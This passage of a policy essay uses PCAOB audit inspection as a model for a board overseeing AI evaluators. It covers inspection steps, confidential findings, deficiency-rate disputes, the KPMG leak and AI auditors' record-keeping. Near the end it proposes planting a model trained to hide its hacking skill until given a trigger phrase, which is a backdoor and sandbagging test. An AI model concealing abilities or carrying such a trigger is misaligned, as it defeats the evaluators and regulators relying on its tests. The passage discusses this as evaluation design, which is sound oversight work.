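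An AI board could start from existing standards, as the PCAOB did in 2003. It could adopt AEF-1 for the terms of an audit. For automated tests, it could draw on the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. But it should give anything it adopts this way an expiry date of perhaps two years, so that its interim standards do not last 23 years, as some of the PCAOB's have.

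## Inspection: how a board examines an auditor's files

The PCAOB reads engagement files to check whether auditors follow the standards, and most of its staff do this work. In 2024 its inspectors reviewed 930 audits at 232 firms, according to a former board member writing for the Cato Institute.

### A PCAOB inspection from start to finish

The number of clients a firm has determines how often inspectors come. Under the PCAOB's *Section 4. Inspections*, the board's rules on the subject, a firm that issues audit reports for more than 100 public companies in one year faces an inspection the next. Firms with fewer public-company clients face one at least every three years. The steps below come mainly from the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*:

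1. Inspectors choose which audits to review. They pick some at random and others because the risk looks high, usually from the firm's latest work. The firm has no say in the choice.
2. They examine parts of each audit, mostly areas that are complex, important or often done badly. They read the engagement file for those areas and interview the people who did the work. The firm must let them copy any record it holds.
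3. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may ask for more documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it on a "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing.
4. The board sends the firm a draft report. The firm has 30 days to respond, and the board attaches the response to the final report after removing confidential details.
5. A firm that disputed the draft can ask the SEC to review the final report, again within 30 days.
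6. The board publishes the report, except for any criticisms of the firm's quality control system. Inspectors can also refer what they found to the board's enforcement staff or to the SEC.

In the audit of a software company, for example, inspectors might look only at how the auditor checked a $3 million contract and ignore payroll and property. Inspectors look for problems, so the PCAOB warns that an inspection report is not a balanced report card on the firm.

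Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They cannot question the company's managers or examine its records, so they can judge whether the auditor had enough evidence but often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong.

The SEC can decline to hear a firm's challenge to an inspection finding, and may overturn the finding only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The statute bars the firm from then appealing to a court (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*).

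The easier route is to persuade the board to drop a finding before the report is final. In July 2026 a law firm wrote that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The public never sees the draft, so readers of a clean report cannot tell whether the auditor did good work or persuaded the board to drop its criticisms. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post raises the second possibility about the largest firms' unusually good results in 2026, but only as speculation. An AI board could reduce such doubts by publishing how many draft findings it dropped from each report, and why.

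### What the report contains

The examples in this table are invented.

| Part | What it covers | Example | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.A | The auditor signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence | Nobody checked the contract behind a $3 million sale | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of the board's standards or rules | The auditor failed to tell the audit committee something it had to disclose | Yes |
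| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including those the firm found itself | A partner owned shares in a client | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | The firm rewards partners for winning clients and ignores how well they audit | Only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months |

The public parts identify each company by a letter and usually its industry, such as "Issuer A" in technology. A Part I.A deficiency does not mean the board has found misconduct, and the auditor may have done the missing work by the time the report appears.

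### Why some criticisms stay secret

Congress used confidentiality to encourage firms to fix problems with their quality control. If a firm addresses a quality control criticism to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report, the board can never publish that criticism. The board can describe common problems in general reports, but it cannot name the firms involved unless the information is already public. A firm can still tell its clients' audit committees about the criticism.

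The firm does not have to solve the problem completely. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Guidance Concerning the Remediation Process* (2013), it must show "substantial, good faith progress". Suppose inspectors find that a firm's staff too readily accept managers' estimates, and the firm responds with a training course. The board's staff would ask five questions:

- Is the course a change from what the firm did before?
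- Does it address this particular problem?
- Is it well designed?
- Did the firm put it into practice before the deadline?
- Has it worked, or is it likely to?

If inspectors repeat a criticism the next year, more training will probably not be enough. Since 2024 the guidance has suggested that firms with persistent problems consider whether their culture is the cause. It also warns that a firm could be referred to enforcement if it submits only its favourable monitoring results. In 2009 the board revoked one firm's registration partly for a misleading claim about its evidence of improvement.

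The arrangement gives a firm a good reason to fix problems quickly. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published previously secret parts of two reports because the firms had not fixed the problems in time. But a company choosing an auditor during the 12 months allowed for fixes may not know that inspectors have found a serious weakness.

The secrecy can also last much longer than a year. In a typical case, described in slides that PCAOB staff prepared in summer 2026, inspectors review audits of 2024 accounts between April and August 2025, and their report is dated March 2026. The firm then has until March 2027 to improve. The board has taken between four months and three years after that deadline to decide whether the firm did enough. In the slowest case, the public would learn of the weakness in March 2030, more than five years after the end of the audited financial year.

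### How China kept inspectors out

The PCAOB's rules require foreign firms to open their files too. If a country has its own inspectors, the PCAOB can rely on their work to the extent that it finds them independent and rigorous. But for more than a decade the Chinese authorities refused to let it inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States, as Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) recounts. They cited national security, according to The Wealth Advisor.

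Threatening Chinese audit firms did not help much, because they could hardly hand over their files against their government's wishes. In 2020 Congress threatened the companies they audited instead. Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, a company could be removed from US exchanges if the board was unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. According to *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Yu and Heavey, 2022), around 200 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, were at risk.

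In August 2022 the board and Chinese regulators agreed on terms of access, Compliance Week reported. More than 30 of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, taking testimony and reviewing documents, according to CFO Dive. They examined KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December the board announced that it had gained complete access for the first time, and the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credited the act with giving the board the leverage to obtain it. Later that month Congress shortened the period before delisting to two years.

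With this access, the PCAOB published its first inspection reports on firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. But the dispute may not be over. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

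An AI board could face the same obstacle at home. Much of the evidence behind an audit of a frontier developer is on the developer's computers, and the auditor may have no right to copy it. Fining the auditor would not give inspectors access to it. A legislature could instead follow the 2020 act and provide that an audit does not count if inspectors cannot check it. In Illinois, that would expose the developer to the existing penalty for having no independent audit.

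### The 2026 plan to overhaul inspections

The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality control system and use individual files mainly to see how the system works in practice. He called this "our No. 1 priority" (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). In May 2026 the board set up a 12-person advisory panel to help (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Stands Up Panel to Mold Firm Inspection Revamp*, 2026).

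The main argument for the change is that inspectors cannot learn much from a few dozen files about a firm that does hundreds or thousands of audits. In June, Logothetis pointed out in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors now draw conclusions about the whole firm from a sample that is not statistical. If the underlying system is bad, correcting one file leaves the same fault in the files nobody opened. At Arthur Andersen, he said, some people knew the right accounting answer, but the firm had no reliable way to make sure that answer prevailed.

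Many audit firms support the plan. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) quotes the accounting firm RSM, which wants inspectors to look at judgment in critical areas rather than "documentation formalities". The former board member writing for the Cato Institute complains that inspectors fault auditors who reached the right conclusion but did not record the prescribed steps, and would go further than RSM by having the board inspect fewer audits at any firm whose system proves effective.

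That complaint has some force, but an inspector who cannot open the company's books has to rely almost entirely on the auditor's file. If the file has no record of a piece of work, the inspector cannot tell whether the auditor skipped it or did it without writing it down.

Logothetis's example of the cable company Adelphia also shows why the files matter. Under its own procedures, the auditor flagged the client as risky and brought in a special review partner. According to the allegations, that partner's review did too little to affect the outcome. An inspector who read only the firm's procedures might have missed the problem, because the weakness was in how people carried them out on that audit.

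Logothetis says that file reviews will continue and that the board may open more files than before. In their slides, the staff suggest a baseline of 10 to 25 audits a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus further audits that inspectors would choose for particular reasons. In the 2025 inspections, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. If one in ten of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 10 would include none of the deficient audits about 35% of the time, while a sample of 60 would almost always include at least one. With the smaller samples, the board would therefore have to rely more on the targeted reviews to find deficient audits.

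The proposal in the slides would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C with a scale of severity. The worst grade would be "Audit Failure / Not Independent", followed by "Improvement Required" and "No / Limited Improvement Required". These grades would be easier to understand than the present labels, and readers would learn of some significant faults that reports now leave out. But the board would stop publishing minor rule breaches and any breaches of independence that the firms themselves had found.

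Concentrating on firms' quality control systems could also keep more of the inspectors' findings from the public, because new findings about those systems are secret at first by law, while findings about individual audits are public. Logothetis says he does not intend this and wants clearer public reports. For now the slides are only ideas for discussion, and when the PCAOB (2026) posted them in August, it stressed that the board had not approved them.

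Whether a board should inspect an AI auditor's files or its system for doing audits depends on how many audits the auditor does. A firm that audits 300 hiring tools a year in much the same way has a system worth inspecting. An evaluator that examines three frontier developers has very little system beyond those audits, and a board could read all three files.

### What an AI auditor's file must hold

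The PCAOB's timetable would be too slow for frontier AI. No frontier evaluator has 100 clients, so all of them would wait up to three years for an inspection, and developers would replace their models several times during that wait. An AI board should set its timetable by how much harm a bad audit could do. It could hold yearly inspections of anyone who audits for catastrophic risks, and start each inspection within weeks of the audit.

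It would also have to say what auditors must keep. A financial auditor's file contains things like invoices, bank confirmations and notes of a stock count. An AI auditor's file would need at least the following:

| Item | What the auditor should keep | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the model, with its settings, standing instructions and safeguards | Whether the auditor tested the model that people actually use |
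| Access | Each request for access, with the developer's answer and the date | Whether refusals left gaps that the conclusion ignores |
| Prompts and logs | A full record of every test run, including abandoned ones | Whether the scores are right and whether the auditor discarded awkward results |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Staff hours, attempts per task, computing power, tools and any extra training of the model | Whether the model failed or the auditor did not try hard enough |
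| Redactions | The original text, who wanted it removed, and why | Whether the published version misleads |
| Reasoning | Why the evidence supports the conclusion, what counts against it, and who disagreed | Whether the auditor weighed the evidence properly |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files. Changing any part of the model changes the code, so an inspector can tell whether two copies are identical. An inspector can't rely on the product name to identify the model, because a developer can alter a model or its safeguards without renaming it.

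Accountancy has no close equivalent to the effort an AI auditor spends drawing out a model's abilities. A warehouse holds the same number of boxes however cleverly the auditor counts them, but a model's score depends partly on the tester's skill and persistence. Suppose a model completes a certain attack on one attempt in twenty. An auditor who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, while a criminal who tries fifty times has a 92% chance of at least one success. An inspector therefore needs a record of the number of attempts to interpret a report that the model failed.

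Most of this material should take little effort to keep, because computers can log test runs automatically. That weakens the objection about documentation formalities, at least for the technical half of the file. The reasoning still takes time to write down, and the auditor should do so before signing the report, because it is easy to invent a justification once an inspector has asked for one.

Reading it all is a bigger problem, because a single audit can produce thousands of pages of logs. The PCAOB's staff are considering "AI-assisted first-pass inspection", with people following up and making the final decisions. A board for AI auditors would need something similar, and should avoid searching the logs with a model made by the developer under audit.

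### A hypothetical inspection

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help. The developer hires a small evaluator to check. The evaluator builds 30 practice networks and lets the model attack each one five times, for a total of 150 runs. The model never gets in, and the evaluator reports that the evidence supports the claim.

The board picks this audit because the model is much more capable than the one before it. Two inspectors spend a week on the hacking tests and leave the rest of the file alone. The fingerprint shows that the evaluator tested the right model. The logs are less reassuring:

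| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The model tried and failed | 65 |
| The testing software stopped the model after 200 actions | 60 |
| The model refused to take part | 25 |

The evaluator counted all 150 runs as failures. In 12 of the 60 runs that the software cut short, the model had already obtained an administrator's password. The file also contains emails in which the evaluator asked the developer for a version of the model that would not refuse, and the developer declined. The published report does not mention this.

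The inspectors describe these problems on a comment form. The evaluator replies that its lead tester, who has ten years' experience, judged that the model would have got no further with more time. That may have been an honest judgement, but the file contains no note of it and no trial with a higher limit. The evaluator then repeats the 12 promising runs with a limit of 1,000 actions, and the model breaks in four times.

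The board makes three findings:

- **Insufficient evidence.** The evaluator did not have enough evidence for its conclusion when it signed the report. This corresponds to a Part I.A deficiency. It would stand even if all 12 repeated runs had failed, because the evaluator had not done them at the time.
- **A reporting breach.** The evaluator should have disclosed that the developer had refused access. In a PCAOB report this would belong in Part I.B.
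- **A quality control weakness.** The inspectors open two of the evaluator's other audits and find the same limit of 200 actions. It is the default setting in the testing software, and nobody at the firm reviews it. This belongs in Part II.

Although the inspectors have not established how dangerous the model is, the four successful attacks contradict the evaluator's report. The evaluator therefore has to withdraw the report and tell the developer, and the board should alert the developer's regulator.

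Twelve months would be far too long to fix a software setting while the evaluator kept using it to test new models. An AI board could allow 60 days for simple repairs and longer for changes such as hiring and training. It should also immediately tell the other two developers, in confidence, that their audits may have the same fault.

Keeping the developer anonymous would not work well either. The PCAOB can hide one company among thousands by calling it "Issuer A", but anyone who follows the industry could guess which of a handful of frontier developers was "Developer A". The board might as well name the developer and say that the finding is about its auditor.

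### Repeating the test

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could repeat its runs because the model still existed. Re-performing the work is the most direct way to check a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible.

An inspector of financial audits who arrives in August can reread an invoice from December but cannot recount stock that the company has since sold. Similarly, an inspector of AI audits can rescore saved logs but may be unable to repeat the tests if the model has since been changed or withdrawn. If the auditor counted three successes in 50 runs and the inspector counts nine in the same logs, the auditor has made a mistake, even if the original model is no longer available.

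Rerunning the tests is harder, because the developer may have withdrawn the model, retrained it or added new safeguards. A model that uses the internet will find different web pages. If the model now fails an attack that it completed in March, the inspector cannot tell whether the auditor was wrong or the developer has fixed the weakness.

The same model may also give different answers each time it is tested, because developers usually build some randomness into how models choose their words. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. Two honest testers who each run it 100 times could report 36 successes and 26. In 95% of such comparisons, the gap due to chance will be no more than about 13 points. An inspector should therefore not treat a gap of 10 points as an error, but should ask for an explanation of a gap of 30.

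The obvious remedy is to make developers keep an exact copy of every audited model, its settings and the software needed to run it until the time for inspection has passed. Storage would cost very little. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping old software and hardware working would be harder.

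The developer should keep the copy, since every additional place that holds a frontier model gives thieves another target. An inspector could use the auditor's fingerprint of the copy to confirm that nobody had changed it. Repeating all the tests would still be too expensive to do for every audit, so a board could rescore a sample of logs each time and repeat whole tests only when the logs looked suspicious or the conclusion was especially important.

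### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Accounting inspectors see a great deal of confidential business information. The law makes the inspection process confidential and requires the board to protect proprietary information in its published reports. Inspectors of AI auditors would need the same duties, but the material they see could be much more dangerous. The logs might include working attack code or steps towards making a pathogen, and the file might describe how a developer trains its models.

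Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive even for this arrangement, an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. Inspectors could work under similar terms. A summary is a weak substitute for the original because nobody would know if it left out an important message. Someone independent should compare a sample of the summaries with the originals.

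The PCAOB's inspectors can copy anything in an audit firm's possession or control, but a document that an AI auditor could read only on the developer's screen never enters the auditor's files. California makes AI auditors keep supporting documents for ten years, but that rule may not cover a log that never left the developer's servers. The law should require the developer to preserve everything the auditor relied on and to show it to inspectors on request. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of each document, so that inspectors could tell if the developer had later altered it.

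A board that collected these files in one place would hold a list of every leading model's weaknesses. It would be safer for inspectors to read the sensitive parts at the developer's offices and take away only their findings. The inspectors would need security clearance or something close to it, and the board would have to stop them from going straight to work for a competing developer.

The board could let the developer check a draft report for factual errors and dangerous details, but not change the report's conclusions. In the hypothetical case, the board could immediately publish its finding that the evaluator had cut its tests short, but wait to describe how the model broke in until the developer had strengthened its safeguards.

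## What inspection deficiency rates measure

The best-known result of PCAOB inspections is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency. It fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, and at the four largest firms it fell to 8%. The rate alone cannot show whether auditors improved a great deal in a year or inspectors became easier to satisfy. A similar rate for AI auditors would have the same problem and would be based on far fewer audits.

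### The rates from 2020 to 2025

The Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. The rates for 2020 to 2023 come from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025). The later rates come from a PCAOB staff report of October 2026, as summarised in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

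| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 38% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The board's staff first estimated the 2024 rate for all firms at 39%, before they had finished all the reports.

Small firms have much higher deficiency rates than large ones. In the next table, a "network" firm belongs to one of the big international groups of accounting firms.

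| Type of firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six largest US network firms | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign network firms | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The rate for all firms therefore depends partly on which firms inspectors visit. At the 2025 rates, inspecting 100 audits from the six largest firms and 100 from small foreign firms would give a combined rate of about 36%. Inspecting 150 from the six largest and 50 from small foreign firms would give 24%, even though no auditor's work had changed. The mix changes because inspectors visit different small firms from year to year.

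Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the results for each of the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
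| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

The auditors of broker-dealers are inspected under a separate programme and have worse results. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the broker-dealer audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). They looked at 103 audits by 61 firms. The law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) lists too little testing of revenue and a failure to consider fraud when choosing which accounting entries to check among the most common faults.

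### Why the rate is not an error rate

Inspectors mostly pick audits that they think are more likely to have problems, so the 23% deficiency rate for 2025 can't be applied to all audits that year. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) shows how inspectors chose audits at the firms they inspect every year. From 2022 to 2024, they picked about three-quarters because of some risk, such as a merger or a bank with loans on commercial property, and roughly a fifth at random. A special team chose the rest to study new problems.

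In 2024, PCAOB staff expected 37% of the audits selected for risk to have a Part I.A deficiency, compared with 19% of those selected at random. The random rate is the better guide to ordinary audits. But no simple correction would convert one rate into the other, because the two were almost the same in 2023, at 40% and 39%. The random sample also included fewer than 100 audits a year.

Inspectors read only part of each audit file, so an audit that passes may have a serious fault in a part they did not read. Even the deficiency rate for randomly selected audits is therefore not quite an error rate. Inspectors also sample some routine areas that they would normally skip, and in 2024 they found a deficiency in 10% of those.

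Nor does a Part I.A deficiency mean that the company's accounts were false, only that the auditor signed without enough evidence to know.

The rate also depends on where inspectors draw the line between a Part I.A deficiency and a lesser one. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of audits with a deficiency of any kind rose from 67% to about 75%, while the share with a Part I.A deficiency fell. The published figures don't show whether auditors made more mistakes but less serious ones, or inspectors put more of the same mistakes in the lesser categories.

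### The dispute over the 2025 results

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the general counsel's office at the accounting board, doubts that audits improved as much in 2025 as the reports suggest. He explained why in September 2026 on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog.

Kramer first shows that luck is a very poor explanation for the fall in deficiency rates. He calculates that if nothing had changed except which audits the inspectors happened to pick, the chance of a fall as large as EY's would be 1 in 6,000. For the Big Four together, it would be 1 in 14,000. The AI model Claude did the calculations and Kramer checked them. A standard test on the published counts gives odds of the same order of magnitude. The calculation treats the audits as random picks, but most were not, so a change in how inspectors chose audits could also have lowered the rate.

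He then argues that the fall was too steep. The Big Four's rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% on the trend since 2023. One would also expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up. Inspectors reviewed 256 Big Four audits and found 20 deficient, where the two trends would have given about 44 or 36. Different decisions on just 16 to 24 audits would therefore account for the whole gap.

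The decline Kramer describes also looks larger because it starts in 2022, when the rate was at its recent peak. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, and Deloitte's was 4% that year, lower than in 2025. The group's 8% rate is its lowest in these six years, but it is not far from what the same firms had achieved before.

Kramer's other main clue is the dates on the reports. In 2025 all four were dated 26 February. In 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Kramer thinks it more likely that firms challenged the draft findings and the board removed some of them than that two new board members needed time to settle in. Settling in would not explain why they were ready to approve two reports in May but EY's only nine weeks later.

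A successful appeal to the SEC is also possible, but he considers it less likely. The board normally publishes the rest of a report while the SEC reviews a finding, and no such partial reports appeared.

EY's report came last and showed the biggest improvement. Demetrios Logothetis, the board's chairman, used to work at EY, as did his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant. Kramer wants confirmation that they stayed out of decisions about their old firm, though he does not accuse them of anything. He suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors for the draft findings.

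Kramer admits that his suspicion requires "piling one speculation on top of another", but he finds it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to better audits at four firms at once. Two statements made before the new members took office in February 2026 weaken his case. On 25 September 2025 the acting chairman, George Botic, a former head of inspections, said preliminary results already showed lower rates at the six largest firms. A week later EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025).

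A rate below 10% would have meant at most six deficient audits out of 64. Unless EY was already counting on getting findings dropped, most of the fall from 18 had happened before any late intervention, which could only have cut the number from six to three. Inspectors might still have been more lenient with firms during the inspections themselves. The House of Representatives had voted in 2025 to abolish the board, and its staff had reason to feel vulnerable.

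Deficiency rates fell most among the smaller US firms that are inspected yearly, from 52% to 18%, so favouritism towards the Big Four cannot fully explain the decline. The rate for foreign network firms rose slightly. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports a similar rise in a survey by an international group of audit regulators, in which the share of inspected audits with at least one finding has grown since 2022. The cause of the decline therefore lies mainly in the United States, but it could be a change in the auditors or in the inspectors.

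EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI. That would help explain EY's results but not its competitors'. The PCAOB's staff gave a broader explanation for the 2024 improvement, citing more in-person work, better training of junior staff and closer supervision. The results for randomly selected audits fit this explanation well, since their Part I.A deficiency rate halved between 2023 and 2024 under a board that its critics called too aggressive.

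Better audits probably account for a good part of the 2025 fall, and more lenient inspections may account for some of it. The board has not offered its own explanation. When it published the staff report in October, Logothetis said that "we are working to identify the factors that produced these results".

### Do fewer restatements mean the inspectors are wrong?

Some critics think the deficiency rate was too high to begin with. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member writing for the Cato Institute, points out that over the past decade companies corrected their accounts less often while inspectors found more deficiencies. She concludes that inspectors measure paperwork and that real audit failures are becoming rarer.

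The two trends cover different periods. Deficiency rates rose from 2020 to 2023 but have since fallen below their 2020 level. At some firms they also fell over a longer period. KPMG's rate fell from 46% in 2013 to 13% in 2025, and PwC's fell from 30% in 2019 to 9%, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. At those two firms, deficiency rates have moved in the same direction as restatements.

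But Ho is right that few deficiencies lead to a restatement. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 312 audits by the six largest audit firms and found 39 deficient. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 led to a restatement, and that the number of restatements has been in single digits in recent years.

This is roughly what one would expect even if the deficiencies were serious. Suppose 3% of companies have a major error in their accounts, and that these companies are no more likely than others to have a careless auditor. Out of 100 careless audits, 97 would be of companies whose accounts had no major error. The auditors would have been no use in the other three cases, where the accounts had the kind of error that audits are meant to catch.

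Restatements are also a poor count of errors, because a company corrects its accounts only after somebody notices a mistake. If auditors became worse at noticing mistakes, restatements could fall while the accounts got worse. A better test would compare later restatements at companies whose audits had a deficiency with those at similar companies whose audits had none. One restatement in a year is far too few for that comparison.

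Ho's complaint about paperwork can also be tested. When a firm goes back and does the missing work, it learns whether its original opinion was right. If the board published those outcomes, readers could see how many deficiencies were only gaps in the record and how many had hidden an error.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

In 2013 inspectors found 23 of 50 KPMG audits deficient. To improve its results, the firm hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had helped inspect it. According to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*, Sweet copied the board's inspection plans to his own computer before he left.

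In 2015 Sweet gave his new bosses the confidential list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. The Justice Department says David Middendorf, who headed the KPMG department responsible for audit quality, asked him for it. KPMG also recruited a PCAOB inspections leader that year. Prosecutors said she passed on information before she left the board and afterwards got more from a former colleague there.

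People at KPMG used the lists to recheck audits before they were inspected. The SEC found that this produced a "substantial improvement" in the firm's 2016 inspection results. People at the firm obtained the list again in 2017, but colleagues found out and reported it before anyone could change the files. One partner also tried to win business with confidential information about the inspection of another audit firm.

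KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams, in some cases by sharing answers.

The criminal cases later collapsed because of a ruling on what counts as property, not because anyone disproved the leak. Prosecutors had charged the defendants with taking the board's property. After an appeals court ruled in another case that certain confidential government information was not property, the government conceded that it had not proved its case (King & Spalding, *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). A judge threw out the convictions in February 2024, along with the guilty pleas of Sweet and two others (Jarvis, 2024, *Ex-KPMG Exec, Ex-Oversight Staffer Get Convictions Vacated*; Bloomberg Government, *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud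 Convictions Thrown Out*).

The case shows how easily a firm could improve its rate if it knew which audits would be inspected. A firm with 1,500 audits, 50 of them due for inspection, would need to tidy only 3% of its files. Its published rate would then provide no information about the other 1,450. Anyone who had used the 2016 rate to judge whether KPMG's audits were improving, or whether inspections worked, would have been misled.

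An AI board could not rely on secrecy to prevent this, because an evaluator with three clients would expect inspectors to look at all three audits. The board would instead have to stop auditors from changing their files. The PCAOB has been moving in this direction by cutting the time auditors have to complete a file after releasing their report from 45 days to 14. An AI auditor's file is mostly digital, so the auditor could lodge a fingerprint of the whole file with the board on the day it signs, which would expose any later change.

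### Three bad audits out of twelve

Suppose an AI board inspects 12 audits by one evaluator and finds three deficient. The rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%. An evaluator with a long-run rate between 5% and 6% would have three or more deficient audits out of 12 about once in 40 times, and one with a long-run rate of 57% would have three or fewer about as often. The board would therefore have very little basis for predicting how many of the evaluator's next 12 audits will be deficient, even though it knows the exact count for the 12 it inspected.

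Ranking evaluators would be no easier. If one evaluator had three deficient audits out of 12 and another had six, the difference could easily be chance. Two equally good evaluators with nine deficient audits between them would differ by at least three about 40% of the time. The board would need about 58 audits from each evaluator to have an 80% chance of telling a true deficiency rate of 25% from one of 50%, which would take 19 years at three audits a year.

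Deficiency rates in accountancy can rest on very few audits. Ellis (2025), in *PCAOB inspection report*, reports that EY's Canadian firm lowered its rate from 50% to 25%. Inspectors looked at four audits each time, so the improvement amounted to one fewer deficient audit. Ellis (2026) reports that they looked at five audits by Deloitte's Canadian firm in 2025. Even finding no deficiencies in five audits would be compatible with a long-run deficiency rate of up to 52%.

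The larger US samples are more informative, but only about big differences. EY's three deficient audits out of 64 give an interval of about 1% to 13%, and KPMG's eight give one of about 6% to 23%. KPMG had the highest rate of the Big Four in 2025, but that could easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the drop in EY's rate.

For frontier evaluators, an AI board should therefore publish what it found in each audit rather than a deficiency rate. A developer's board of directors would learn much more from "The evaluator cut off 60 of its 150 test runs and counted them as failures" than from "25%". The description also shows how serious the fault was, whereas a rate counts an audit with one Part I.A deficiency the same as an audit with five.

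Deficiency rates would make more sense for bias audits of hiring software, which are numerous and fairly alike. If a firm did 300 of these audits a year and the board found 15 deficient in a random sample of 60, the confidence interval for its deficiency rate would be roughly 15% to 38%. That is still wide, but it would be enough to distinguish a mediocre firm from a very bad one.

### Indicators that would be harder to game

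Publishing the results for randomly selected audits separately each year would be an easy improvement. A change in how inspectors judge risk would then no longer look like a change in audit quality. Separate results would not help if inspectors became more lenient, which is the harder part of Kramer's question.

A board could detect whether its inspectors had become more lenient by keeping a set of old files and having inspectors grade a few of them again each year, mixed in with new ones and without the original grades. If inspectors in 2030 passed files that inspectors had failed in 2027, the standard would have fallen. This would work well for AI auditors' files, provided the board removed details, such as model names, that revealed the year. Inspectors might still recognise an old model from its abilities, so the files would gradually become less useful as they aged.

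An auditor can satisfy an inspector who reads its files by writing better files, but it would find it harder to pass a test of whether it detects faults. With a developer's agreement, a board could plant faults for the auditor to find, such as a falsified entry in a safety log or a copy of a model trained to hide its skill at hacking until it receives a certain phrase. The board would reveal the planted faults before the auditor signed its report, so that none were reported to the public as real.

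An auditor that found 12 of 20 planted faults would have a detection rate of 60%, with an interval of about 36% to 81%. One audit can contain many planted faults, so this test would provide more information than 12 inspections. The main weakness is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. A fault that the board invented quickly would not closely resemble one that a developer had spent a year concealing. Auditors might also work harder when they suspected a test, although the developer's users would benefit if auditors always suspected one.

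Repeating an audit's tests would also be hard to game, because an auditor could not prepare for that by polishing its notes.

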